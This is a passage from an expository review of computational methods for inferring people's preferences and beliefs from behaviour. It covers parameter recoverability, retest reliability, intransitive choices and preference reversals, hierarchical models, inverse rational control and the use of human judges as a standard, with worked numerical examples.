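One of the nine simulated agents learned about coins and shocks at two separate rates. The model comparison never identified this agent in the settings tested, and instead selected one with a single learning rate, one that learned only about shocks, or one that learned nothing and reported whatever had just happened. Each pattern always hid the same number of coins, so one look was enough to learn that number, and the agent's learning rate for coins had almost no effect on its answers. Because the comparison penalises extra parameters, it selected simpler agents.

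Usée and colleagues then fitted all nine models to 50 people. The best model for the group had a single learning rate and an initial expectation about shocks, but it was best for only 20 individuals, and the agent that learned nothing was best for 14. This is weak evidence about whether people learn about gains and losses at the same rate, because a simpler model would probably have come out best even if the rates differed. Usée and colleagues acknowledge that the predictable coins probably contributed to the result.

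They had also tested whether the winning model could be recovered when there was almost no noise, but a participant with the average fitted noise would act on her own decision only about 86% of the time. When they simulated new agents with the participants' fitted values, the same model won again. This second check was useful because a model can be recoverable at one level of noise but not at another.

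### What people's motivation looks like a month later

Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, tested their method in stages, from simulation to a second visit by participants. Computational phenotyping describes a person by the fitted parameters of a model. Participants rated rewards (such as a chocolate cookie), punishments (such as the screech of a chalkboard) and efforts (such as climbing five flights of stairs). They also chose between two items of the same kind, and accepted or refused trade-offs such as climbing the stairs for the cookie. The model gave each item one hidden value and used three scaling parameters to translate these values into ratings, choices and acceptances.

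In 1,000 simulated agents, the correlation between true and recovered scaling parameters was 0.91 for ratings, 0.57 for trade-offs and 0.04 for choices between two items. The scaling parameters are hard to recover because, as in the first section's ten-trial example, doubling all the hidden values and halving all the scaling parameters leaves every prediction unchanged. Choices between two items are especially uninformative about the scale, because a large scaling parameter with similar values is hard to distinguish from a small one with widely spread values. The spread of an agent's values was therefore hard to recover (0.42 to 0.46), but the average value it placed on each kind of item was recovered well.

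Jaffré and colleagues tested 67 people twice, four weeks apart. Fifty-eight of them also squeezed a handgrip for sums from one cent to 20 euros, although they knew the money was fictitious. The model of this task had a weight for the incentive, a cost of effort and a fatigue parameter.

The simulations show roughly how well the two visits could have agreed. If estimates correlate at 0.89 with the true values, and the errors on the two visits are independent, the two sets of estimates for people who haven't changed should correlate at about 0.89², or 0.79. The third column below gives this expected correlation for each parameter.

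| Parameter | Recovery in simulation | Expected agreement if nobody changed | Agreement between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of efforts | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Average value of punishments | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Average value of rewards | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Handgrip: weight of the incentive | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Handgrip: cost of effort | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Handgrip: fatigue | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.18 |

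The fatigue parameter had the lowest agreement between visits, but 0.18 is about what a perfectly stable trait would give if measured this badly. The result for the cost of effort is more worrying, because the method recovers this parameter well, yet its estimates agreed much less across visits than estimation error alone would predict. Either people's dislike of effort changed within a month or the model misdescribes how they weigh it. The calculation cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it assumes that the simulated agents differed from one another about as much as the people did.

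Other evidence on validity was mixed. People who reported more fatigue on questionnaires placed a more negative value on effort (the correlation was −0.47 for two of the questionnaires). But the value of effort inferred from ratings and choices did not correlate significantly with the cost of effort inferred from the handgrip, and the two estimates of sensitivity to reward did not agree either. Simple summaries of behaviour were generally as stable as the model's parameters. Jaffré and colleagues had expected the model to filter out noise, and suggest it may differ from the process that produces the behaviour.

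### Twelve weeks of the same seven tasks

A researcher who tests people only twice cannot distinguish a steady trend from a random change. In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024) therefore had 90 people perform seven tasks every week for 12 weeks. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from lasting differences between people.

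| Task | Parameter | Intraclass correlation | Change with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between lotteries | Liking for risk | 0.95 | Rose |
| | β | 0.90 | Rose |
| Money now or more later | Discount rate | 0.93 | Fell |
| | β | 0.91 | Rose |
| Two slot machines | Weight on the difference in value | 0.49 | Rose |
| | Weight on relative uncertainty | 0.61 | Rose |
| Press a key or hold back | Effective size of rewards and punishments | 0.99 | Rose |
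| | Learning rate | 0.90 | No clear trend |
| | Tendency to press for rewards and freeze at threats | 0.48 | Fell |
| | Rate of random lapses | 0.45 | No clear trend |

Attitudes to risk and delay, which matter most for inferring preferences, were among the most stable. However, the figure for risk comes from a lottery analysis that covered 58 of the 90 people and left out those who almost always took the safe ticket.

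A parameter's level can also change over time even when its intraclass correlation is high. In this task, people discounted future money less as the weeks went by, and chose more consistently. The difference between the first and last of the 12 weeks could mean that people became more patient, but they may equally have grown used to the questions.

Schurr and colleagues repeated the analysis on simulated agents whose parameters never changed, and the estimates were almost perfectly stable. They concluded that people's parameters really do vary. That is reasonable if the models are right, but a wrong model can also produce estimates that change between sessions. For example, in their task of pressing or holding back, the standard model fitted the first session adequately and later sessions poorly. It fitted well again once they changed it so that people could treat a neutral outcome as a reward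 when the alternative was a punishment.

Practice can also reduce reliability by making people perform alike. Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, turned the same kind of task into a game about repairing robots. In the first experiment, 103 people learned about eight robots over 30 trials each, and returned up to three times within four weeks. Most reached nearly perfect performance, and the retest reliability of one parameter was only 0.379. A second experiment, with 110 new people, used 24 robots for 8 to 12 trials each, so participants had to keep learning. Reliability ranged from 0.696 to 0.989, which suggests that the first game's design was partly responsible for its poor reliability.

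Over longer intervals, agreement can be much worse. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reports six-week intraclass correlations for how far people followed estimated value and how far they sought out uncertain options. These were around 0.5 in two of three gambling tasks, but 0.11 and 0.30 in the third. *Reward-specific learning parameters change across normative adolescent development* tested young people about every nine months. Most of the model's parameters could be recovered from simulated data with good to excellent correlations, but estimates from real participants correlated at only 0.11 to 0.48 across the first three occasions. Adolescents change in nine months, so some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in the participants.

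### The same parameter in another task

The second section suggested that an observer could learn a woman's planner from a game. The observer could use it in other tasks only if her parameters carried over to them.

Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave 548 people five tasks, and 115 of them repeated the tasks two weeks later. Retest reliability was good to excellent, and nearly all the parameters were recoverable in simulation. But parameters that should have measured the same thing in different tasks were generally unrelated. Only those resembling β were related across tasks.

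Eckstein and colleagues (2022) had found much the same in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*. Their 291 participants, aged 8 to 30, completed three learning tasks in one session. Parameters for decision noise were consistent across tasks to some extent, but learning rates were not, and in some cases they rose with age in one task and fell with age in another. A learning rate can therefore stably describe how someone plays one game without predicting how she learns in another.

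### When inconsistency counts against the model

Someone who picks A over B with probability 0.8 will pick A twice in a row with probability 0.64 and B twice in a row with probability 0.04, so she repeats her choice only 68% of the time. Noise alone would make her contradict herself on almost a third of repeated questions, so that much inconsistency is not evidence that her preferences changed.

The softmax rule makes the stricter prediction that odds multiply across choices. If a person picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so she should pick A over C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If she does so only 60% of the time, she may still rank A above B and B above C, but fixed values with a single β cannot describe her choices.

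Some apparent noise has a pattern. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026), Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues asked people to choose between coloured cards, each with its own changing chance of a reward. They told participants that a card's position on the screen was irrelevant, and tested them on this before the game began. On trials where both colours differed from those on the previous trial, the last reward gave no information about either card. People were still about 4 percentage points more likely to pick the same side again if it had just been rewarded. The effect appeared in a sample of 504 people and persisted over three days of practice in another 158. An observer whose model includes only colours would treat these choices as noise and infer too low a β.

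#### Intransitive choices

If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of fixed values can represent her preferences. Amos Tversky tried to produce such cycles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The payoff fell by 25 cents each time the chance of winning rose by 1 in 24. He showed the chances as sectors of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to choose the higher payoff when comparing neighbours, but the safer gamble when comparing the two extremes, because they would notice the difference in chances.

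Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who seemed prone to such cycles. Each then chose between every pair 20 times. Most showed the predicted cycle in their majority choices, and he concluded that their preferences were intransitive.

However, small majorities can easily arise by chance in 20 trials. Someone who is indifferent between two gambles will pick a given one at least 13 times with probability 0.13. In *Statistical issues in measurement*, Iverson and Falmagne (1985) reanalysed the data with a test that properly accounted for the many orders a transitive person could have. They found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight people.

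Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) raised a deeper objection in *Transitivity of Preferences*. Suppose a woman has one of three rankings at any moment, each a third of the time: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. Her preferences are transitive at every moment, yet she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. A cycle in the majority choices therefore refutes a single fixed set of values but is compatible with changing ones. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many fitted a mixture of transitive rankings.

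Their test assumes that a person draws a new ranking for every choice. Michael Birnbaum (2011) objected in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that people may instead keep one set of preferences for a whole block of trials and sometimes choose against them by mistake. Overall choice frequencies can't show which view is right, because they don't show how often a person's preferences change.

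#### Preference reversals

The evidence for preference reversals is much stronger. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets and later to price each bet separately. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth just under $4 on average. Of the students, 127 (73%) priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

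The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that careless experiments had produced the effect. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they paid participants according to their answers. People who chose the safer bet still priced the riskier one higher about 70% of the time, while people who chose the riskier bet priced the safer one higher about 13% of the time. Equal random errors in choosing and pricing would not produce such an imbalance. However, the riskier bet leaves more room for overpricing, because nobody has reason to price the safer one above $4. Larger errors in pricing the riskier bet may therefore account for part of the imbalance.

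In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) investigated why preference reversals occur. They also had people compare each bet with a fixed sum of money, which let them separate intransitive preferences from inconsistent pricing. About 10% of the reversals came from intransitivity and about two thirds from overpricing the riskier bet. They suggested that people give more weight to the dollar amounts when they have to answer in dollars.

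An observer who assumed that choices and prices express the same values would infer one ranking of the bets from the choices and the opposite ranking from the prices. The observer could reconcile them by treating choices as revealing the real preference and modelling prices as a distorted version of it. That requires a decision to trust the choices, because the data would fit equally well if the prices were right and the choices distorted.

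#### Other options on the table

The softmax rule also implies that a third option cannot change the ratio in which people choose the other two. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) tested the weaker prediction that adding an option never makes an existing one more popular. They added a decoy that was clearly worse than one product but not clearly worse than its rival. The first product's share of choices rose by about 9 percentage points on average.

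This result is harder to explain away than Tversky's cycles, because neither a mixture of people with different fixed values nor one person whose values vary from day to day can produce it, as long as the decoy does not affect the values themselves. However, the effect may depend on how the options are presented. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that it typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a number for each quality. So the most convincing violations of fixed values may be more common in questionnaires than in shops.

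### Differences between people, and drift within one

Studies often combine data from many people because each person makes too few choices for a precise estimate. If one person picks A over B 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time, their combined choices are evenly split, and an observer who fits one reward function to both will infer indifference. Hong and colleagues ran the same risk when they pooled data from ten pilots to imitate them.

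Pooling distorts the estimate even when everyone prefers A. Suppose one person picks A 95% of the time and another picks it 65% of the time. Together they pick it 80% of the time, so the pooled estimate of β times the difference in value is 1.39, the same as in the ten-trial example. Separate estimates for the two people are 2.94 and 0.62, which average 1.78. Pooling makes the typical person look more careless or closer to indifferent than she is, and a larger sample doesn't correct the error.

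The same happens to one person whose preference varies from day to day. If she picks A with probability 0.95 on half of her days and 0.65 on the other half, her overall record looks like that of someone with a constant probability of 0.8. An experimenter can tell the two apart by repeating questions both within a day and on different days. On average, she repeats her choice 72.5% of the time within a day, but 68% of the time between randomly chosen days. Someone with a constant probability would repeat it 68% of the time in both cases. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take more than 800 repeated pairs of each kind, within-day and between-day.

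#### What hierarchical models repair

A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling everybody and fitting each person alone. It estimates the distribution of a parameter across the group and uses it as a prior for each member. In the simplest case,

$$\hat\theta_i = w\,x_i + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e_i^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the estimate from person $i$'s own data, $e_i$ its standard error, and $m$ and $s$ the mean and standard deviation of the group. Take the person who picked A in 8 of 10 trials, with an estimate of 1.39 and a standard error of 0.79. If the group has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the model moves her to about 0.95. Had she picked A in 80 of 100 trials, her standard error would be 0.25 and the model would move her only to 1.31.

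A hierarchical model reduces the average error, since extreme estimates from short records are often partly due to luck. But it makes the estimate worse for someone who really is extreme, and it depends on the assumed shape of the group. When Schurr and colleagues tried to fit everyone's lottery choices together, the calculation did not converge, probably because those who almost always took the safe ticket were so unlike the rest. A hierarchical model also can't recover information that the behaviour never contained. In the coin-and-shock task, its estimates of how fast people learn about coins would mostly reflect what was assumed about the group.

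For repeated sessions, Zorowitz and colleagues divide each parameter into parts:

$$\theta_{i1}=\mu_1+c_i-d_i, \qquad \theta_{i2}=\mu_2+c_i+d_i.$$

The group means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ include any practice effect that everyone shares, $c_i$ is what is lasting about person $i$, and $d_i$ is half of the change specific to that person. If $c$ and $d$ are independent, the correlation between sessions is the variance of $c$ minus the variance of $d$, divided by their sum. With variances of 0.8 and 0.2, the correlation is 0.6. Sampling noise should not enter $c$ or $d$, because the model estimates it from the individual choices. But $d$ includes anything else that differs between the two days, such as mood, a new strategy or a failure of the model.

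Schurr and colleagues used 12 sessions and a weekly questionnaire to divide the change further, into practice, mood and a remainder they called noise. Happier people chose more randomly between money now and money later, but had fewer lapses when they had to press a key or hold back. The remainder was still large for most parameters. They modelled mood as affecting everyone in the same way, so if it raised a parameter in one person and lowered it in another, that difference would count as noise.

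Hierarchical fitting also changes what a reliability figure means. Schurr and colleagues' main model grouped sessions by person and pulled each person's estimates together. When they refitted the data as if every session came from a different person, stability fell for every parameter, and to below 0.5 for most. The higher figures describe how stable the underlying values seem to be after a dozen sessions. If a clinician or an assistant has observed someone only once, the reliability of their estimate is closer to the lower figures.

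## Inferring beliefs: tasks with known payoffs, and human judges

An observer might not know whether a woman's choices come from what she wants or from what she expects, even if she makes the same choices every month. Suppose she can stay at home or walk to a café that may be closed. If she believes the café is open with probability 0.8, and an open café is worth 10 units to her, the walk is worth 8. The walk is also worth 8 if she believes the probability is 0.4 and an open café is worth 20. If staying at home is worth 7 and β = 1, she walks to the café 73% of the time in both cases.

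An observer who knows that the café is worth 10 to her can divide 8 by 10 to infer that she gives it an 80% chance of being open. An observer who knows her belief can instead divide 8 by that probability to recover the payoff. But an error in the quantity the observer takes as known will cause an error in the other. An observer who thinks the café is worth 16 to her will infer that she gives it only a 50% chance of being open, and will conclude that she is pessimistic when she just likes coffee less than the observer assumed.

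An experimenter who can pay her doesn't need to know either quantity. If $p$ is her belief, $u$ the value of an open café and $c$ the value of staying at home, the log-odds of her setting out are β(pu − c). Paying her $b$ for setting out, whether or not the café is open, raises the log-odds by βb. Paying her $b$ only if she finds it open raises them by βpb. Dividing the second increase by the first gives $p$. In the example, an unconditional payment of 1 unit raises the frequency of her walks from 73% to 88%. A conditional payment of the same size raises it to 86% if $p$ is 0.8 and to 80% if $p$ is 0.4. Distinguishing 86% from 80% at two standard errors takes roughly 150 to 200 choices. The method also assumes that the offer doesn't change her belief, but offering to pay her if the café is open might well make her suspect that it is shut.

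### When the payoff is known

Most studies of beliefs use tasks in which the researcher already knows, or thinks they know, the payoff. Rawat and Rust give chess as an example of a known reward, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

Professional tennis has a similarly clear payoff. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied where professionals aim their serves (the receiver's left, right or body). A server who only wants to win, and who judges the odds correctly, will mix directions only if each gives him the same chance of winning. The data contradicted this prediction, and the researchers calculated strategies that would have improved many leading servers' chances against the same receivers.

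If these servers want only to win, they must be misjudging the odds. However, a server who avoids one kind of serve to spare a sore shoulder would produce the same pattern, and an observer who assumed he wanted only to win would wrongly conclude that he was misjudging the odds.

### False beliefs about a game's physics

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) inferred what people believe about the effects of their own actions. They cite a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when predicting the path of a thrown object. Someone with such a belief might steer in a way that makes sense given that belief and still crash.

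Reddy and colleagues infer what a player believes from her actions in tasks with known rewards. They assume that she follows the softmax rule, but works out the value of each action from the probabilities she believes rather than the real ones. Their algorithm adjusts the action values and the believed probabilities together to make the observed actions probable, and penalises any mismatch between the values and what the beliefs and known rewards imply. An ordinary method for learning how a system behaves, which records each action and what followed it, can't reveal a false belief because the outcome the player expected may never have occurred.

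Observing a player in one task is not enough to infer her beliefs. If she is always trying to reach the same flag, an observer can explain whatever she does by supposing that she expected it to take her straight there. Several tasks with different goals rule out most such explanations, because the same beliefs have to explain her behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that a player may expect a button to do what another button really does, but not something that no button could do. This assumption makes the inference easier, although it is presumably wrong for some people.

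In simulated grid worlds, the method learned the agents' beliefs accurately, and both remedies improved its accuracy. Reddy and colleagues then used an IRL algorithm to infer the rewards of agents with false beliefs on new tasks. The algorithm inferred the rewards correctly when it was given the learned beliefs, but not when it assumed that the agents' beliefs were correct. So an observer can learn a false belief from tasks with known rewards and use it to infer unknown rewards on other tasks, provided that the belief stays the same. In principle the method could learn rewards and beliefs together, but Reddy and colleagues found that it was usually too hard to learn the correct beliefs without known rewards.

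They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, the game in which Hong and colleagues' players failed to allow for gravity. The inferred physics explained the players' actions better than the real physics did. That alone is weak evidence that the players believed the inferred physics, because a fitted model can also fit errors that have other causes. For example, a player who reacts late may look like one who expects the craft to respond sooner than it does.

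Reddy and colleagues also used the inferred physics to assist players. When a player pressed a button, the system estimated where she expected to go and took the action that would actually take her there. This is a more demanding test than fit, because a badly wrong estimate of her expectations would steer her to the wrong place. But a correction for slow reactions could also help her land, so the players' success with the assistance is stronger evidence that the inferred physics describes how they fly than that it describes what they believe.

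### Inverse rational control

The players of Lunar Lander could see where their craft was, but in many situations people and animals must also estimate the state they are in, and may do so badly. Inverse rational control is a method that uses an agent's actions to infer those estimates, the assumptions behind them and the agent's cost function. "Rational" means the agent does what is best according to its own model of the world, which may be false.

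In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) tested an early version on a simulated animal that foraged at two boxes. Food appeared and vanished at random, and coloured lights gave unreliable hints about whether it was there. In the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 per step and vanished with probability 0.05, but the animal believed these probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Opening a box reduced the animal's reward by 0.3 units, and each step of travel reduced it by 0.2. Wu and colleagues fixed the value of food at 1 to set the unit, but the observer had to infer the penalties and the false beliefs.

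Beliefs and preferences are easy to confuse, as a simplified forager that ignores the lights and considers only its next attempt shows. One step after it empties the first box, the chance of finding food there again is 15%, and after two steps it is 27%. The forager believes these chances are 20% and 34%. The penalty for opening the box is 0.3, so the forager waits two steps before trying again. An observer who assumes that it knows the real chances will conclude that the penalty is between 0.15 and 0.27.

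After a long absence, the forager instead underestimates the chance of food. It believes the chance levels off at 67%, when it really levels off at 75%, so it is too reluctant to make a long journey back. A low cost of opening the box can't explain that reluctance, but a high cost of travel might. The observer therefore needs to see behaviour in many situations to separate the costs from the beliefs. Wu and colleagues report that their method recovered both from simulated behaviour. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) also reports recovering both, using simulated brain activity as well as behaviour.

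#### Catching fireflies

Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, moved to a task that neuroscientists were already using with animals. A target, the "firefly", blinks briefly on the ground of a virtual world. The player steers towards it with a joystick and earns a reward by stopping close enough. There are no landmarks, so she must work out her position from how the ground's texture flows past, and she becomes less certain of where she is as she moves.

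In a one-dimensional version without any visual feedback, the player's belief consists of a best guess μ about her position relative to the target and a variance σ². After an action $a$, these become

$$\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t+g\,a,\qquad \sigma^2_{t+1}=\sigma^2_t+\sigma_0^2.$$

The gain $g$ is how far the player thinks each action carries her, and σ₀ is how unpredictable she thinks her movement is. Suppose each push carries her 1 metre but she thinks it carries her 1.25. She will stop 1 metre short of a target 5 metres away. A player who knows how far each push carries her but wants to save effort might also stop 1 metre short, if that is close enough for the reward. When the target is 10 metres away, the player with the false belief stops 2 metres short and the one saving effort still stops 1 metre short, so varying the distance separates a false belief from a dislike of effort.

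Solving the player's problem afresh for every combination of beliefs and costs would take far too long, so Daptardar and colleagues first trained a neural network to act well across the whole range of combinations, with the combination as one of its inputs. They could then use the network to calculate how probable the observed actions would be for a player with given beliefs and costs, and adjust those beliefs and costs step by step to make the actions more probable. The observer can't see what the player sees, so Daptardar and colleagues filled in her most probable visual impressions. In a later paper with the same title, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) instead drew 50 samples of what she might have seen and averaged over them.

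In the one-dimensional task, the estimated 95% intervals contained the simulated players' true values in almost all cases. The two-dimensional estimates were also accurate, and the method closely tracked the players' changing beliefs about the firefly's position. Kwon and colleagues used 500 trials of 5 to 15 time points each, a realistic number because real subjects repeat the task hundreds of times.

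These simulated players came from the same family of models that the observer searched. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that inferring rewards and beliefs together is generally ill-posed, and that they can do it only because they describe both with a few parameters. They also warn that a good fit to a real animal's behaviour wouldn't show that the animal's way of choosing belongs to that family of models.

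#### From simulated players to monkeys and people

In *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, Chen (2022) fitted the model to monkeys and reports that it captured their behaviour. The fitted model implies that a monkey changed how much it relied on its eyes when the joystick behaved unexpectedly, and that it valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. The second conclusion raises the café problem again, because a monkey that expected to miss the side targets would also try less hard to reach them. Only the model's assumptions about uncertainty and effort distinguish that expectation from a lower value.

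In *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, Chen, Noel and colleagues applied the method to 14 autistic people and 25 others. The autistic participants took more sharply curved paths and accelerated faster at the start of a trial. According to the fitted models, they underestimated how fast they were turning and were less bothered by the effort of using the joystick.

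The difference between the groups on any one parameter was small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates. Chen and colleagues separated the groups better by finding the weighted combination of parameters that best distinguished them. But with about ten parameters and only 39 people, such a combination would separate two groups to some extent even if the groups did not differ, and they report no test on new participants. They also did not check the inferred beliefs independently, for instance by stopping people halfway and asking them to point to the target.

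In monkeys, brain recordings may offer an independent check on inferred beliefs. *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex* reports recordings from a region at the back of the brain in three monkeys performing a firefly task. Researchers decoded hidden features of the task from the activity of many neurons, and the decoded values predicted the monkeys' errors on individual trials. If the decoded position is wrong in a way that matches where the monkey stops, the monkey probably misjudged its position. With only the steering data, a researcher could attribute the same error to laziness.

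In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (2015), Golub, Yu and Chase studied monkeys that moved a cursor with their brain activity alone. They inferred the monkeys' assumptions about the cursor from that activity and found that mismatches between these assumptions and the cursor's real behaviour explained roughly 65% of movement errors. An observer who attributed every error to a false belief would have exaggerated how wrong the monkeys' assumptions were, because about a third of the errors must have had other causes.

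### Blurred sight or costly effort

An observer watching a simple hand movement may not be able to tell whether the person failed to see something or didn't think responding was worth the effort. Inverse optimal control, a method related to inverse rational control, assumes the movement is the best response to the person's uncertainty and costs, and infers one or the other from it. Kwon and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Felix Schmitt, Constantin Rothkopf and others that inferred how people sense and act in a real-world motor task. Later work in this line jointly estimates perceptual uncertainty, movement variability, effort costs and beliefs about the target.

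A simplified case shows how such a method can separate them. A woman follows a wandering dot with a cursor. At each step, she moves her estimate of the dot's position a fraction $K$ of the way towards where she sees it, then moves the cursor a fraction $L$ of the way towards her estimate. $K$ should be smaller if her sight is blurrier, and $L$ should be smaller if she minds effort more.

Suppose the dot jumps 10 centimetres and stays there. With $K$ = 0.5 and $L$ = 0.8, her cursor has covered an average of 4 centimetres after one step and 6.8 after two. With $K$ = 0.8 and $L$ = 0.5, the averages are the same. Swapping the two numbers never changes the average response, so nobody can tell from that average whether she sees badly or dislikes moving.

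How much the cursor shakes can help distinguish the two explanations. If the dot moves in independent random steps, the best $K$ is 0.5 for someone whose visual errors have twice the variance of those steps, and 0.8 for someone whose errors have 0.31 times that variance. The woman with the blurrier sight makes visual errors about 2.5 times as large, and they make her cursor shake 2.5 times as much. If her sight is sharp but she wrongly believes that the dot hardly moves, she will also choose a small $K$, but her cursor will shake much less. This works only if the observer can tell such shaking from unsteadiness of the hand, so a model of tracking must also estimate the variability of movement.

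Researchers can also fix the physics of a task and infer what a person is trying to do. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* describes simulated players that tried to minimise errors in either position or velocity. The researchers used the differences between these players to identify both objectives in real ones. They could check their inferences about people by telling them which strategy to use or by asking them afterwards, but for monkeys they had only behaviour.

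### Human judges as the standard

Agreement between a method and human judges is weaker evidence that the method is right if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a method and a judge each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions about a person correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions, and the answers they share are right 94% of the time. If they always err together, they agree on every question, but their shared answers are right only 80% of the time, so the higher agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

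Shared errors are likely when a researcher builds a method to imitate how people reason, or when judges have the same false beliefs as the person they are watching. For example, a judge who underestimates inertia may see a pilot overshoot a landing pad and conclude that she was aiming for the ground beyond it.

#### Lunch, and the temptation of doughnuts

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people an animated student looking for lunch. There were three possible food trucks but only two parking spaces, one hidden behind a building. In one scene, the student walks past the nearest truck until he can see the hidden space, finds a second truck there, and returns to the first. People tend to conclude that he was hoping for the third truck. A Bayesian model that inferred desires and beliefs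 together matched people's average ratings closely and did better than simpler models.

The path doesn't determine how much he wanted the third truck or how likely he thought it was to be there. Suppose walking round the building lowers his total reward by 1 unit. If the third truck would be worth 4 units more to him than the first, he should go if he thinks there is at least a 25% chance it's there. If it would be worth 10 units more, a 10% chance is enough. The model and the judges must both use prior assumptions to choose among these explanations, and their agreement suggests that the assumptions are similar. It can't show that the assumptions are true, because the student is a cartoon and has no real preferences to check them against. His problem is also simpler than the forager's. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind assumed that hidden facts stay the same until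 the agent sees them.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) infers preferences while allowing for false beliefs and temptation. In one example, a person on the way to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in. An observer who assumes consistent planning will conclude that he prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model allows for hyperbolic discounting, so it can infer that he prefers the café but gave in when the doughnuts were close. It can also account for whether he knew that a place was open.

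People who saw the same choices as the model also attributed some of them to false beliefs or temptation, and seemed to allow for these when they judged what the chooser liked. This is good evidence that an observer who assumes near-optimal choice leaves out explanations that ordinary people find natural, but weaker evidence that those explanations are right. A man who regularly stops for doughnuts may simply like them, and judges who think he ought to prefer vegetables could agree with one another and with the model while being wrong about him.

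#### Judges with an answer key

Researchers can score the judges if they know the right answer. Collette, Pauli and colleagues, in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, first taught 43 people which foods two agents liked. One agent shared the participant's tastes and the other had different ones. The participants then watched each agent choose between slot machines that delivered these foods with different probabilities. They never saw which food came out. They sometimes had to choose a machine for themselves, and at the end they had to eat what one of their chosen machines delivered.

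The participants knew the agents' preferences, so they could infer what was in the machines. They chose their own best machine equally often after watching either agent, but were worse at ranking the other two after watching the agent with different tastes. A model that inferred the machines' contents explained almost every participant's choices better than one that copied the agent, even when the researchers let the copying model reverse the choices of an agent with opposite tastes. So people can do a version of this inference quite well when they know the preferences, but the café's observer, who knows neither the preference nor the belief, has a harder job.

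In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) moved in three stages from simulated agents to people. In their games, a chooser picks one of two ways to pay herself and a stranger between 1 and 5 units each. Their Utility Bayesian Model describes an observer who predicts each choice, then uses it to make a Bayesian update about how much the chooser cares about her own payoff, the stranger's payoff and the gap between them.

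Stanley and colleagues first checked in simulation that the model recovered known preferences. They then had people predict the choices of artificial agents with preset preferences, and finally had people predict one another's choices. The model described people's predictions better than non-Bayesian alternatives did. It also outperformed more than 15,000 models in which observers sort others into types. With artificial agents, the researchers could check people's beliefs against known preferences, but only for agents that follow the programmed rule. When people predicted one another, the researchers had to estimate the choosers' preferences from their choices, so they could compare the predictors' beliefs only with those estimates.

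In that comparison, predictors correctly expected choosers to care mostly about themselves. Choosers weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. But predictors initially expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, while the choosers' estimated preferences showed the opposite. Anyone using human judges as the standard would therefore have marked the estimates wrong.

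The judges may not be the ones who erred, though, because the two kinds of aversion are hard to separate. Consider a simplified version of the model in which all payoffs count in proportion to their size:

$$U = w_s x + w_o y - e\max(y-x,0) - g\max(x-y,0).$$

Here $x$ is the chooser's payoff and $y$ the stranger's, $w_s$ and $w_o$ are the weights on them, $e$ is the aversion to being behind and $g$ the aversion to being ahead. One woman has $w_s$ = 0.6, $w_o$ = 0.3, $e$ = 0.3 and $g$ = 0.1, so she minds being behind more than being ahead. Another has $w_s$ = 0.8, $w_o$ = 0.1, $e$ = 0.1 and $g$ = 0.3, so she minds being ahead more. They value every possible outcome identically, so no choice in any such game could tell them apart. For example, an outcome of 5 for the chooser and 1 for the stranger is worth 2.9 to both women, and the reverse is worth 0.9 to both.

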